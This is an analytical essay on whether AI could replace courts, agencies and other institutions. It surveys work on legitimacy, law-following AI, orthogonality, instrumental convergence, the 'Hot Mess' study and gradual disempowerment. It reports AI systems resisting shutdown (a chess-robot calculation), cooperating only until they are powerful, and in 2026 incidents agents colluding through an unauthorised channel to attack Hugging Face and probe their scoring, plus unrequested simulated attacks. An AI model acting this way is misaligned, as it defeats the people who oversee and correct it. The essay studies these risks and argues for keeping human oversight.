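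Ball's own writing is more cautious. By August 2026 he was working at OpenAI, where he introduced a blog on how to preserve a free society. In that post, *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) wrote that human institutions "should retain primacy in the direction of world affairs", even if they have to change in ways that would seem alien today. He also wants people to be able to trace any high-stakes AI action to a responsible person or a human-controlled organisation. In an earlier interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that democratic government is "meant to be reactive", responding to the people's impulses. Ball has not argued that machines deserve to rule. His remarks about the Supreme Court predict what will happen, while the post sets out what he hopes for.

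Dunn (2026), in *The silent coup*, reports that an act of the UK Parliament contains words written by a language model, and that officials decided not to publicise this. Dunn relies mostly on unnamed sources. The words are binding because Parliament passed them, as they would be if a junior official had written them. But when members vote on a text without reading it closely, they leave many of the decisions to whoever drafted it.

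### What gives anyone the right to decide

Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind other people. Social scientists also use the word for the public's belief that somebody has this right, which can be mistaken. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to the people it affects and to face correction, removal or punishment if it was wrong. Consent is people's agreement to be governed. Hardly anyone gives it explicitly, so the term usually refers to elections and the freedom to vote a government out. Ball uses "consent" in a more practical sense, for the cooperation that rulers have always needed from soldiers, officials and taxpayers.

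Some philosophers think that authority is justified by good results. Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally justified if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Pilots obey air traffic controllers for this reason. The view is most persuasive when mistakes do serious harm. Suppose that courts try 1,000 innocent people a year, and that human judges convict 50 of them where an AI would convict 10. Keeping the human judges would then send 40 more innocent people to prison, and the fairness of the procedure would probably not console them. People must also want more from a court than fairness, because deciding cases by coin toss would treat every defendant alike.

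Others think authority rests on fair procedure. A doctor may know that her neighbour would live longer without whisky, but this gives her no right to take it from him. The philosopher David Estlund thinks it is a mistake to conclude that people should be in charge because they know better. The procedural view is strongest when people disagree about what a good result would be. If half a town wants a road and the other half wants a park, an AI designed to produce the best result has to use one side's idea of what is best. A vote gives the losers the same say as the winners and another chance later, so they can accept defeat without admitting that they were wrong.

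Estlund combines the two views. He thinks a procedure must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, but also that democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would. If an AI made better decisions than officials do, that would satisfy only one of his two requirements.

*The threat of algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) extends Estlund's worry about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, to rule by algorithms. If public decisions have right answers, and algorithms find them more reliably than people do, the results view seems to give algorithms a claim to rule. But people might then be unable to follow the reasoning behind decisions that bind them, or to take much part in making them. Danaher considers two responses. "Resistance" would keep algorithms out of such decisions, even if that made the decisions worse. "Accommodation" would help people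 keep up with the algorithms, for example by enhancing human abilities. He thinks neither is likely to succeed without risking other things we value about making decisions together.

A defender of algocracy can reply that opacity is not wrong in itself. A minister who hides her reasons breaks a duty to the public, but an algorithm has no such duty, so perhaps the standards that condemn the minister don't apply to it. This reply is less convincing because, in practice, an agency chooses the algorithm, and the agency owes the public the same reasons it would owe if its own staff had made the decision.

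Since Danaher wrote, language models have also weakened the objection that AI decisions are opaque, because these models can give written reasons for their decisions. Those reasons may not be what caused the decision, but the same can be true of a judge who reaches a verdict first and finds the argument afterwards. An appeal court checks whether the judge's written reasons support the verdict, not how the judge arrived at it, and it could check an AI's opinion in the same way. An AI might therefore be able to explain its decisions well enough for a court, but nobody could punish it for a bad one.

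### A tax bill, a sentence and a constitutional ruling

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026), Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey imagine a taxpayer who learns she owes $100,000 in back taxes and that the government will place a legal claim on her home. When she objects, officials tell her a new AI system found the debt. They don't know exactly how it found it, but they assume it is unbiased and makes no errors.

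Most of these problems have a simple remedy. The law usually determines how much tax a person owes, so there is a correct answer, and results matter a great deal. The taxpayer does not need to know how the system found the debt if officials can show her the income she left out and the rule that applies to it. She could check both herself, just as she could if an anonymous tip had led to the audit. With that safeguard, AI would bring large gains, because it could answer her objection in minutes, apply the same rule to everybody and make each audit very cheap.

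Without the safeguard, a mistake can do enormous damage. Hartzog and Silbey cite a Dutch case in which an AI system falsely accused 30,000 parents on welfare of fraud and left them without recourse. When an official misjudges what fraud looks like, she harms people on her own caseload, but the same error in an AI system harms everyone who fits the description. Once discovered, the system's error is easier to correct for everyone at once. But someone has to look for it, and an official who could lose her job over the error has more reason to look than one who can blame the software.

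In Hartzog and Silbey's other example, a judge gives a defendant convicted of fraud a much longer sentence than the prosecutor recommended or similar offenders recently received. She says that her AI system avoids bias and has calculated the best balance between deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and incapacitation, by a method that is reliable but unknowable. Hartzog and Silbey object that nobody can explain the sentence, so the state is using force without answering for it, and that nobody can tell whether a similar person would receive the same sentence. They also argue that mitigating factors, such as whether the defendant "takes responsibility", call for a human judgement about his story, which statistics cannot supply.

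Hartzog and Silbey's point about similar defendants is the weakest of the three. A researcher could give the AI the same case 1,000 times, changing only the defendant's race or address, to see whether the sentence changed, which would be impossible with a human judge. Judges' sentences vary too, and two conscientious judges could easily disagree on Hartzog and Silbey's question of whether someone should get ten months or three years. If an AI gave every such offender 18 months, many people would consider that fairer. AI sentencing would also be cheaper, and defendants would wait less time to be sentenced.

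But a sentence also condemns a person on behalf of the community, and condemnation should come from someone who takes responsibility for it and can be ashamed if it was unjust. Having a human judge is not enough. The defendant in the example can question his judge, but she cannot answer him. Her signature would make her accountable only if she understood the reasons for the sentence, had time to disagree with it and sometimes did. Ball's requirement that a person be responsible for every high-stakes action faces the same difficulty.

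Constitutional rulings are harder to hand over to AI than tax assessments. Developers can train a tax system on returns that experts have checked, but no one has a comparable set of correct constitutional rulings, because lawyers disagree about how to interpret a constitution. Some look for what the text meant when people adopted it, and others for what its principles require today. Anyone who trained an AI to decide these cases would have to choose between such theories, and much of the public debate about the court is over that choice.

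Farrell and Shalizi think language models are very well suited to explaining how a general document applies to situations its drafters never anticipated. They note that a senior Pentagon official wants staff there to have AI agents test their plans against the national defence strategy. But they warn that a model may give radically different answers depending on how the question is worded. Developers can also build in blind spots, as Chinese companies do when they train models to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre. A constitutional court must sometimes rule against the government, so a government would have strong reason to want this kind of influence over an AI court. If it gained that influence, it could change the constitution without a vote.

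Speed and cost matter less for a supreme court than having accountable people, because it hears few cases and its rulings may stand for generations. In the United States, citizens can criticise the justices by name, elected politicians choose their successors, and Congress can remove a justice for serious misconduct. These controls are weak, but they help to explain why governments accept defeat in court. A court has no soldiers, and a government that loses a case complies mainly because the public expects it to. An AI might write better-argued rulings, but a president could ask why he should obey a product that a private company can change at any time.

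### Are current systems a "death sentence"?

Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", including the rule of law, universities and the free press, and they expect the harm even when people use the systems as designed. They give three reasons. People who hand skilled work to AI lose their skills, so the institution stops passing them on. The institution's rules become hidden in the software, where its members can no longer question or adapt them. Colleagues also deal with one another less, which weakens their commitment to a shared purpose.

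Their evidence is suggestive at best. Employees of the FDA, the US drug regulator, reportedly found that its AI system invented studies. In one survey, 42 per cent of people who received "workslop", AI output that creates more work for others, came to see the colleague who sent it as less trustworthy. These are real problems, but institutions have survived faulty software and distrust between colleagues before. The claim that AI can only draw on the past is also out of date. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could search the internet and run new experiments, although they were poor at choosing which ones to run.

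Hartzog and Silbey make a better point in a footnote crediting the legal scholar Ari Waldman. AI may shift human judgement rather than replace it, for example from doctors treating a patient to programmers designing a system. Such programmers would still make moral choices, but they would make them earlier and without meeting the people affected. A patient who wants to object may not know whom to ask.

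Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that any claim that AI destroys institutions needs a baseline. According to the abstract of his paper *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to function and pay too little attention to how badly real ones sometimes work. People who cannot get a lawyer often have no realistic alternative to imperfect help from AI. In a review of both papers for Jotwell, Paul Horwitz observes that Perlman wants an ordinary weighing of harms and benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey can be read as demanding precaution against an irreversible catastrophe. Horwitz compares AI to an accelerant poured over a house already on fire, because people had been losing their commitment to institutions long before AI.

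Perlman's comparison works better for advice than for authority, because a tenant can ignore bad legal advice from an AI or get a second opinion, but she cannot ignore an eviction order. The argument for precaution depends on whether the damage would be permanent. A court could switch off a sentencing program in an afternoon, but if it had trained no new judges for 20 years, it would have few people to replace the program.

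### The narrow corridor

Bullock and colleagues focus on the balance between the state and its citizens. They borrow the "narrow corridor" from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that people are free only where the state is strong enough to protect them and society is strong enough to restrain the state. An overbearing state rules as it pleases, while a weak one leaves people at the mercy of whoever is powerful locally. State and society have to grow stronger together to stay in the corridor.

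AGI could upset the balance of power between state and society in either direction. It would let a government watch everyone, enforce every rule and run its agencies with hardly any staff who might object. But it could also make companies and other private groups so capable that the state kept little real power. For example, an AI arbitrator in a wealthy district might settle disputes within an hour, while the public courts take a year. Residents would see less and less reason to pay for public courts, which would then become slower, so more people would leave them. Elections would continue, but the elected government would decide very little, and people who could not afford the arbitrator would still have to use the slow public courts.

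The remedies for these dangers conflict. Keeping AI out of public agencies protects citizens from an overbearing state, but it also makes the private arbitrator more attractive. Bullock and colleagues therefore favour mixed institutions, in which the state uses AI but people keep meaningful oversight. Ball takes a similar view, drawing on the American Founders' attempt to set powers against one another. He rejects both a world where any malicious individual can easily harm millions and one where a single company controls the economy.

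Farrell and Shalizi doubt that anyone knows which outcome AI would make more likely. They cite Yang's argument that repression deprives a government of the data it needs to predict unrest, because frightened people hide their opposition. An authoritarian government could therefore monitor everybody and still fail to predict unrest. The narrow corridor usefully describes what could go wrong, but it doesn't show how likely either outcome is.

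### AI that obeys the law

AI might also make governments more lawful. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) consider AI agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts. They argue that in high-stakes settings such as government, developers should design these agents to obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law and to refuse orders to break it. Earlier proposals of this kind required someone to translate each law into computer code, but language models can read the law as written.

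If an official ordered a search of a critic's tax records for something embarrassing, a frightened clerk might give in, but a law-following agent would refuse. The millions of agents that Ball pictures obeying a leader without question would then obey only lawful orders. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, consider it essential to verify that agents will obey the law before a government entrusts them with power.

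The proposal would give AI agents legal duties without giving them the rights of a person. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds that existing law, including in Spain, already has comparable arrangements, but is less confident about the engineering, because an agent might obey the law while its developers are testing it and break it once they stop watching. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ball cites the incident as evidence that agents can act beyond their assigned tasks in ways their operators did not anticipate or authorise. Until developers can reliably prevent such behaviour, a government cannot count on its agents to refuse illegal orders.

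Developers would also have to choose which laws an agent should follow. *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier essay on the idea, proposes that AI obey a defined set of human rules rather than every law. A commenter objected that an AI that follows human preferences will obey any obviously good law anyway. But an AI agent working for a government takes orders from particular people, and many laws exist to protect everyone else from what those people want.

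A law-following AI agent would have the most difficulty with orders whose legality is disputed. Suppose a president tells an agency to stop spending money that Congress has approved, and each side has a serious legal argument. If the agent refuses, software has overruled an elected president. If it complies, a president could get any order carried out by having a clever lawyer write a memo supporting it. The agent could instead follow existing court rulings and put the order on hold until a judge decides. That is probably the best design, but it works only if both sides already accept the courts' rulings. A law-following agent could therefore make courts more effective, but it would still depend on them to settle what the law is.

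## Whose ends such systems would serve

An AI agent that follows the law obeys its commander only within limits that courts have set. Many arguments for replacing institutions depend on a stronger assumption, that AI would serve human ends even if nobody could restrain it. People who rely on this assumption, which is premise 4, often leave it unstated. In the reasoning that Farrell reconstructs, human expertise stays useful only for telling the machines what people want. This assumes that the machines will obey and that people want the same thing.

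A goal here means an outcome that a system's actions tend to bring about in many situations, whether or not the system feels anything. A government that hands its housing agency over to a very capable AI could make this decision based on any of at least five assumptions about the AI's goals, each with different consequences for tenants.

| Assumption | What would happen to the housing |
|---|---|
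| AI obeys whoever commands it | The minister gets the allocation he orders, whether or not it is fair |
| AI looks after humanity | People get homes according to some idea of what is good for everybody |
| AI has ends of its own | Tenants do well only while housing them helps the AI with something else |
| Greater intelligence brings better morals | The AI works out what a just allocation would be and carries it out |
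| AI has no goals and is a social technology | The results depend on the people who build, own and use it |

### Obeying a commander

An obedient AI is aligned in the sense used here, but its commander's ends may be bad for everybody else. Suppose the housing minister wants fewer opposition voters in a marginal constituency, and orders the agency to delay repairs there until some of them move away. If 400 officials ran the agency, he would need many of them to cooperate, and a few would probably refuse or tell a newspaper. The obedient agents that Ball described in 2025 would delay the repairs as ordered.

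Giving everybody an obedient AI would spread this power more widely, but it would not make the results good for everybody. A landlord's AI would look for the highest rent that a tenant could bear, while the tenant's AI looked for legal grounds to pay less. Both would serve human ends. Which of them did better would depend on housing law and on how much compute each side could afford. (A whole society can drift away from what its members want even if every AI in it obeys somebody.)

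An optimist could reasonably hope that an elected government would command AI on the public's behalf, but that hope relies on elections to choose the government and courts to restrain it. The more faithfully AI carries out orders, the more it matters who can give them. Obedient AI could therefore make many officials redundant while making it more dangerous to lose the institutions that control their superiors.

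### Looking after humanity

The AI might instead pursue the good of people in general, whoever was in charge. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, accepts that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond any human's) that values human welfare. Somebody would still have to specify what human welfare is, and people disagree about that.

The disagreement can leave even a perfectly willing AI without an answer. Imagine a town that can afford a clinic, a school or a flood wall. Its residents fall into three equal groups, which rank the projects as follows:

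- Group A: clinic, school, flood wall
- Group B: school, flood wall, clinic
- Group C: flood wall, clinic, school

Two-thirds of the town prefer the clinic to the school, and two-thirds prefer the school to the flood wall, but two-thirds also prefer the flood wall to the clinic. Whichever project the AI chose, there would be another that most of the town preferred. The 18th-century mathematician Condorcet discovered this problem. More intelligence does not remove it, because the AI already knows everyone's ranking.

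If the AI asked how strongly people felt, residents would have as much reason to mislead it as the bakery's neighbours had. It would also need a way to compare the strength of different residents' feelings, and it would have to decide whether to count people not yet born, who might benefit most from the flood wall. Each of these choices favours some people over others, and "do what is best for humanity" settles none of them.

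In the most attractive version of this assumption, the AI has no fixed idea of human welfare. It talks to every resident at length, proposes compromises that no council would have thought of, explains its choice and accepts correction. Such a system might govern a town much better than the present council. But a lasting procedure for consulting residents, weighing their answers and correcting the AI is itself an institution, so the AI could make the town's existing institutions dispensable only by becoming part of a new one. Without such a procedure, the company that trained the AI would in effect decide whose idea of welfare the AI followed.

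### Ends of its own

Both assumptions so far hold only if developers can give an AI the goals they intend. Many researchers doubt this because of two claims from the early literature on AI risk.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating the digits of pi. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to another goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows for a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

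Bostrom illustrates the distinction between intelligence and good sense with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. This man cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He might arrange for every painful dental appointment to be on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks his preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could be extremely good at planning either way.

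As Bostrom himself says, the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people use it as though it showed that hostile AI was likely, which needs a separate argument. Bostrom did guess that an AI with a simple goal would probably be easier to build than one with human values. That guess looks weaker now than in 2012, because language models learn from human writing and can describe human values in detail. However, an AI can describe a value accurately without acting on it.

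The companion claim, instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called these tendencies "drives". His best-known example is a chess robot that resists being unplugged. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 games a year for the next ten years. If somebody switches it off, it wins none. If resisting has a one in ten chance of success and uses up computing time worth 50 games, the comparison is

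resist: 0.1 × 10,000 − 50 = 950 games

comply: 0 games

A robot that chooses whichever action leads to the most victories will therefore resist, even if it has no fear of death or dislike of people. Bostrom gives similar reasons for an agent to keep its final goals unchanged, improve its reasoning and technology, and acquire resources.

Giving an AI a modest goal may not stop it from seeking more resources. Bostrom argues that an AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep gathering resources to recheck the count. This holds only if the extra checking sacrifices nothing that matters to the AI's goal. Similarly, a housing AI whose only goal was to keep the waiting list below 500 families could keep seeking more money and more control over planning to become ever more certain of meeting that goal.

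The argument holds only if the agent's goal extends into the future, the agent can foresee the effects of its actions, and it values staying within its instructions less than what it would gain by breaking them. Omohundro defined his drives as tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them. But in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) he doubted that simple prohibitions would work, because a capable system would treat a barrier to its goal as another problem to solve.

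Omohundro also assumes that advanced AI will have consistent goals. He gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so wastes fuel driving in circles. An AI able to modify itself would have a reason to remove such inconsistencies. The town in Condorcet's example also has circular preferences, but nobody can remove those without overruling some of the residents. Bostrom is less sure that an AI would remove its inconsistencies, since an agent unlikely to meet anyone who could exploit them loses little by keeping them.

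Together, these arguments show that an AI could do great harm without malice, and that nobody can infer good ends from ability alone. They do not establish how often training produces such an AI. That is hard to measure because, as Bostrom points out, an AI might cooperate only while cooperation was the best way to pursue its goal, and its behaviour could change abruptly once it had enough power to do without people. Good behaviour by an AI-run housing agency that a government can still shut down is therefore limited evidence of how an agency would behave if the government could not shut it down.

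### Would a more intelligent AI be a better one?

Many people doubt that an AI intelligent enough to govern a country would have a goal as foolish as making paperclips and care about nothing else. Müller and Cannon (2021) develop this doubt into an argument in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They think the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI could escape human control concerns general intelligence, which is like ours but greater, while the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent has been given.

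Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program is harmless because it can't reason about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider electricity supplies and its opponents' weaknesses, as Omohundro's robot does. Müller and Cannon see no reason why an AI that can think this broadly couldn't also question whether winning at chess matters. They argue that since people raised to pursue a bizarre goal can reflect on it and give it up, a more intelligent AI should be able to do the same.

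The mathematician Olle Häggström replies that the AI could ask the question and still keep its goal. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021), he imagines a paperclip-maximising AI that wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It judges "better" by the number of paperclips, and since changing its goal would usually lead to fewer of them, it decides against the change. It might agree to change, still for the sake of paperclips, if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy it but promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return.

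Häggström's answer also fits the general, who gives up a battle to help win the war, but it fits less well a general who resigns because he concludes that the war is unjust. People sometimes revise their deepest aims, and Häggström suggests this is partly because we don't clearly know what those aims are. His paperclip maximiser, by contrast, knows its final goal exactly. So the disagreement depends partly on whether real AI systems will have a single, explicit final goal, which neither paper establishes.

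A philosopher who believes in moral realism has another reply. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anybody happens to want. If so, a superintelligence might discover that killing people is wrong, much as it might discover a theorem. Häggström points out that the discovery would protect us only if three things were true:

1. There is an objectively true morality.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
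3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that learns it will act on it.

Häggström calls the combination a "Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three claims. Someone who gave each an even chance, and thought them independent, would give the combination a 12.5 per cent chance. Häggström is sceptical of the combination but does not rule it out. He admits that if it were true, his reply about paperclips would fail, because he assumes there that an AI can have a stable goal such as making paperclips.

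The third claim is the most doubtful, because people often know what is right and fail to do it. Müller and Cannon respond that several traditions in ethics, including Kant's, hold that really knowing what is right also motivates a person to do it. But Bostrom argues that even if a fully rational being would be motivated by moral truth, an AI could be superb at planning and lack whatever other faculty full rationality requires.

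Even an AI that acted on the true morality might not protect human interests. In his later book *Superintelligence*, as Häggström recounts, Bostrom considers the possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence would then have reason to convert all available matter into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion or so galaxies are used to maximise pleasure. The proposal sounds absurd, but it shows that anyone who trusts AI to find the right morality is also trusting that this morality would leave room for people.

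### Accepting AI successors

Some people would not regard AI with ends of its own as a failure. The best known is the computer scientist Richard Sutton, whom the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel describes as a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards). In *The future of AI*, Sutton calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says people should embrace it with courage and pride. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he told an audience that it would be wrong to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, that they might eventually assert themselves as our successors, and that people should not resist their rise.

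His position is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. If an AI could have experiences and projects as rich as ours, its being made of silicon would be a poor reason to keep it in permanent service. Parents do not usually think a child's life has gone well only if it served their plans, and most people do not think it is a tragedy that the world will one day belong to descendants whose values they might find strange. Anyone who thinks this way about descendants needs a reason to think differently about machines.

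That a change is inevitable is no reason to welcome it, though, and Sutton's case depends on what the successors would be like. The main objection to his view is contained in Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, although Bostrom was not writing about Sutton. Nothing guarantees that a superintelligence would have the scientific curiosity, kindness or love of beauty that might make us proud of it. Our successor could be a machine that covers the galaxy with computers to calculate pi. Unlike a child, who can be expected to share much of human nature, an AI need not share any of it. Anyone who wanted to hand over the world responsibly would therefore first have to find out whether the successors had any experiences and what they valued, which is close to what alignment researchers are already trying to do.

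Sutton's view also does little to support the argument that institutions are dispensable. Someone who believes in AI successors gives up premise 4, because those successors need not serve human ends. Such a believer therefore can't promise that tenants or patients would be better off without their agencies. Sutton opposes centralised control of AI and favours decentralised cooperation. To cooperate this way, people and independent AI systems would need contracts, property rules and a way to settle disputes, so they would have to keep old institutions or build new ones.

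### A technology with no goals

All these disputes might rest on a mistake about what AI is. Farrell and Shalizi, drawing on work with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, think it is a "category error" to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They prefer to compare the models to libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies. A person who asks a language model for advice seems to be talking to a machine, but is dealing indirectly with the many people whose writing it learned from. Farrell and Shalizi note that people have long made the same mistake about nations and markets, treating them as intelligent beings with plans.

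If that is right, we should look at the people around the AI instead of asking what it wants. A housing model that ranks applicants reflects the records officials chose to train it on, the company's priorities and the minister's instructions. This view is a useful corrective to talk of AI as a god, and it fits a model that answers one question at a time very well, but it fits less well when a system works for days, divides a task into steps and tries another approach when one fails. Like a missile tracking a moving target, such a system can pursue a goal even if it has no wishes, so the people it could affect have good reason to know what that goal is.

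Farrell and Shalizi could accept this and still say that language models are bad at pursuing a target. They write that these models are not optimisers and tend to become "hot messes" as they keep reasoning. Their evidence is an experiment. It bears on several of the five assumptions, because an AI that fails at random does not reliably serve anybody's ends, including any of its own.

### Random mistakes and wrong goals

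Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong outcome or by behaving inconsistently. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the resulting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A clock that is always ten minutes fast has bias, while one that is sometimes fast and sometimes slow has variance. The researchers calculated the share of the model's error that came from variance, which they call error-incoherence.

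Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning partly reflects harder questions, but even among attempts at the same question, those with more reasoning than usual were less consistent with one another, although about equally accurate. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were about as consistent or less so, though this trend was noisy.

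In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance. They seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. The researchers conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a stable wrong goal.

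Error-incoherence is easy to misread because it measures variance as a share of total error, not as an amount. Suppose an old model's error has 30 points of bias and 10 of variance, and a new model's has 2 and 8. Error-incoherence has risen from 25 to 80 per cent, although the new model has less error of both kinds. RobertM, who posts on the forum LessWrong, criticises the paper on this ground in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, arguing that a superintelligence with almost no error of either kind could still score as highly incoherent, while a rock would score as perfectly coherent. He accepts the finding about longer tasks but thinks the results on model size are mixed at best. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments do not establish the paper's conclusion even if one accepts its definitions.

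In a reply to RobertM, a representative of the research team agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence, and that the team had measured only one kind of coherence. Another commenter observed that the danger may not depend on coherence at all, because a more capable agent would soon override the wishes of a less capable one, as people do with ants, even if it were disorganised.

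The experiment therefore supports only the claim that models of 2025 gave less consistent answers on longer tasks, which is narrower than the claim Farrell and Shalizi draw from it. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear right answers, and believe their models had no seriously mistaken training objective. They warn that where the objective is badly specified, the errors it causes could come to dominate as models improve and make fewer errors of other kinds. For example, if a city rewards an AI for keeping its housing waiting list short, the AI might become extremely good at discouraging people from applying.

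### The incidents of 2026

The most serious incident looked less like random error. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be working in isolation, but METR's investigation, published in August, found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

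This is an example of an instrumental goal. Nobody asked the agents to attack another company, but learning about the scoring could help them score well. The incident is strong evidence against the assumption that AI does only what its commander intends. It is much weaker evidence that the agents had lasting ends of their own, since the purpose they seem to have served came from the test. It also does not fit easily with the idea of AI as a tool without goals, although Farrell and Shalizi could fairly reply that people designed the test, chose the rewards and failed to contain the agents.

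Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also provide some evidence against the idea that greater intelligence brings better conduct. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's flagship model, with its safeguards against misuse for hacking switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. The attacks were simulated, and two models are too few to establish a trend, but the more capable model overstepped its instructions more than four times as often.

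OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says that the company held it back because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The decision is some reassurance about the company's testing, which found the fault before release. It also means that a leading developer could not yet make its newest model dependably obedient, despite a strong commercial incentive to do so.

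Other evidence is more encouraging. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, a risk rating of "low". A developer's rating of its own product deserves some caution, though, and a low risk while people can still withdraw a model is weak evidence that the risk would stay low once they can't. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to their number. In the example above, averaging 16 answers would cut the new model's variance from 8 points to half a point but leave its 2 points of bias. This is useful for a forecast or a diagnosis, but not for an action that can't be repeated, such as demolishing a block of flats.

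Developers have changed their training as well as their tests. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it improved its alignment and security work. Such measures could make the next models considerably safer, but they depend on outsiders and staff finding the failures, and on somebody having the power to stop the training.

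### Which assumption the argument needs

AI could make institutions dispensable only if it looked after humanity and kept doing so after the bodies that could correct it were gone. The assumption that it would do this is the most appealing of those that would support premise 4, but it has the least evidence. Nothing known about AI makes this impossible, but the successes so far are with systems that people supervise. No experiment has shown that a developer can specify what is good for a divided population, let alone train an AI to pursue it without supervision.

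If intelligence brings morality, as some hope, the same result would need less engineering. That hope rests on three disputed philosophical claims and a further guess that the true morality favours human beings, and the tests of 2026 do not support it.

There is more evidence for obedience. Models follow ordinary instructions well enough for millions of people to use them at work, though the most capable ones sometimes go beyond their instructions. If developers solve that problem, the systems will reliably serve whoever gives the orders, and the public will still need a way to choose and dismiss that person. The view of AI as a social technology leads to a similar conclusion, since it leaves all the ends with people, who have to settle their disagreements somehow.

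AI could in theory have ends of its own, and the incidents make this harder to dismiss, but they do not show that any current system has a stable purpose independent of its training and its task. Anyone who believes that AI has its own ends has the strongest reason to keep institutions that can inspect an AI and shut it down while people still have the power to do so.

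## What happens to people's power when their work is not needed

People can inspect an AI system or shut it down only while they have some power over the governments and companies that run it. Part of that power comes from being needed. A government needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its decisions and soldiers who will obey it. A company needs staff and customers, and a broadcaster needs an audience. Anyone who can refuse to fill one of these roles has a little power, even without a vote. If AI filled them all instead, the powerful would have much less reason to respect people's legal rights, even if the law still granted every right it does today.

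*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is probably the fullest version of this argument. The title refers to people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as each comes to need them less, without any sudden takeover. People influence these systems explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and implicitly because the systems run on human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has lived in a society without it.

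Governments that depended on their subjects have still seized their property and murdered them in huge numbers. But even those governments needed people to run them, and they tended to collapse eventually if they could not meet their people's basic needs. A government that ran on AI might not face that limit.

### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of output for over a century. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. Someone in a rich country can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas are paid to supply it and she is paid for some other job. If AI did most of the work, as in Restrepo's model, most income would go to the owners of compute. Without anyone deciding to ignore her, she would lose her influence as a customer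 along with her wages.

That loss need not make her poorer. Suppose household spending fell from 70 to 7 per cent of the economy while the economy grew twentyfold. Households would buy twice as much as before, but firms would make 93 per cent of their sales to other buyers, perhaps companies building data centres for one another. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford necessities, for instance because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy.

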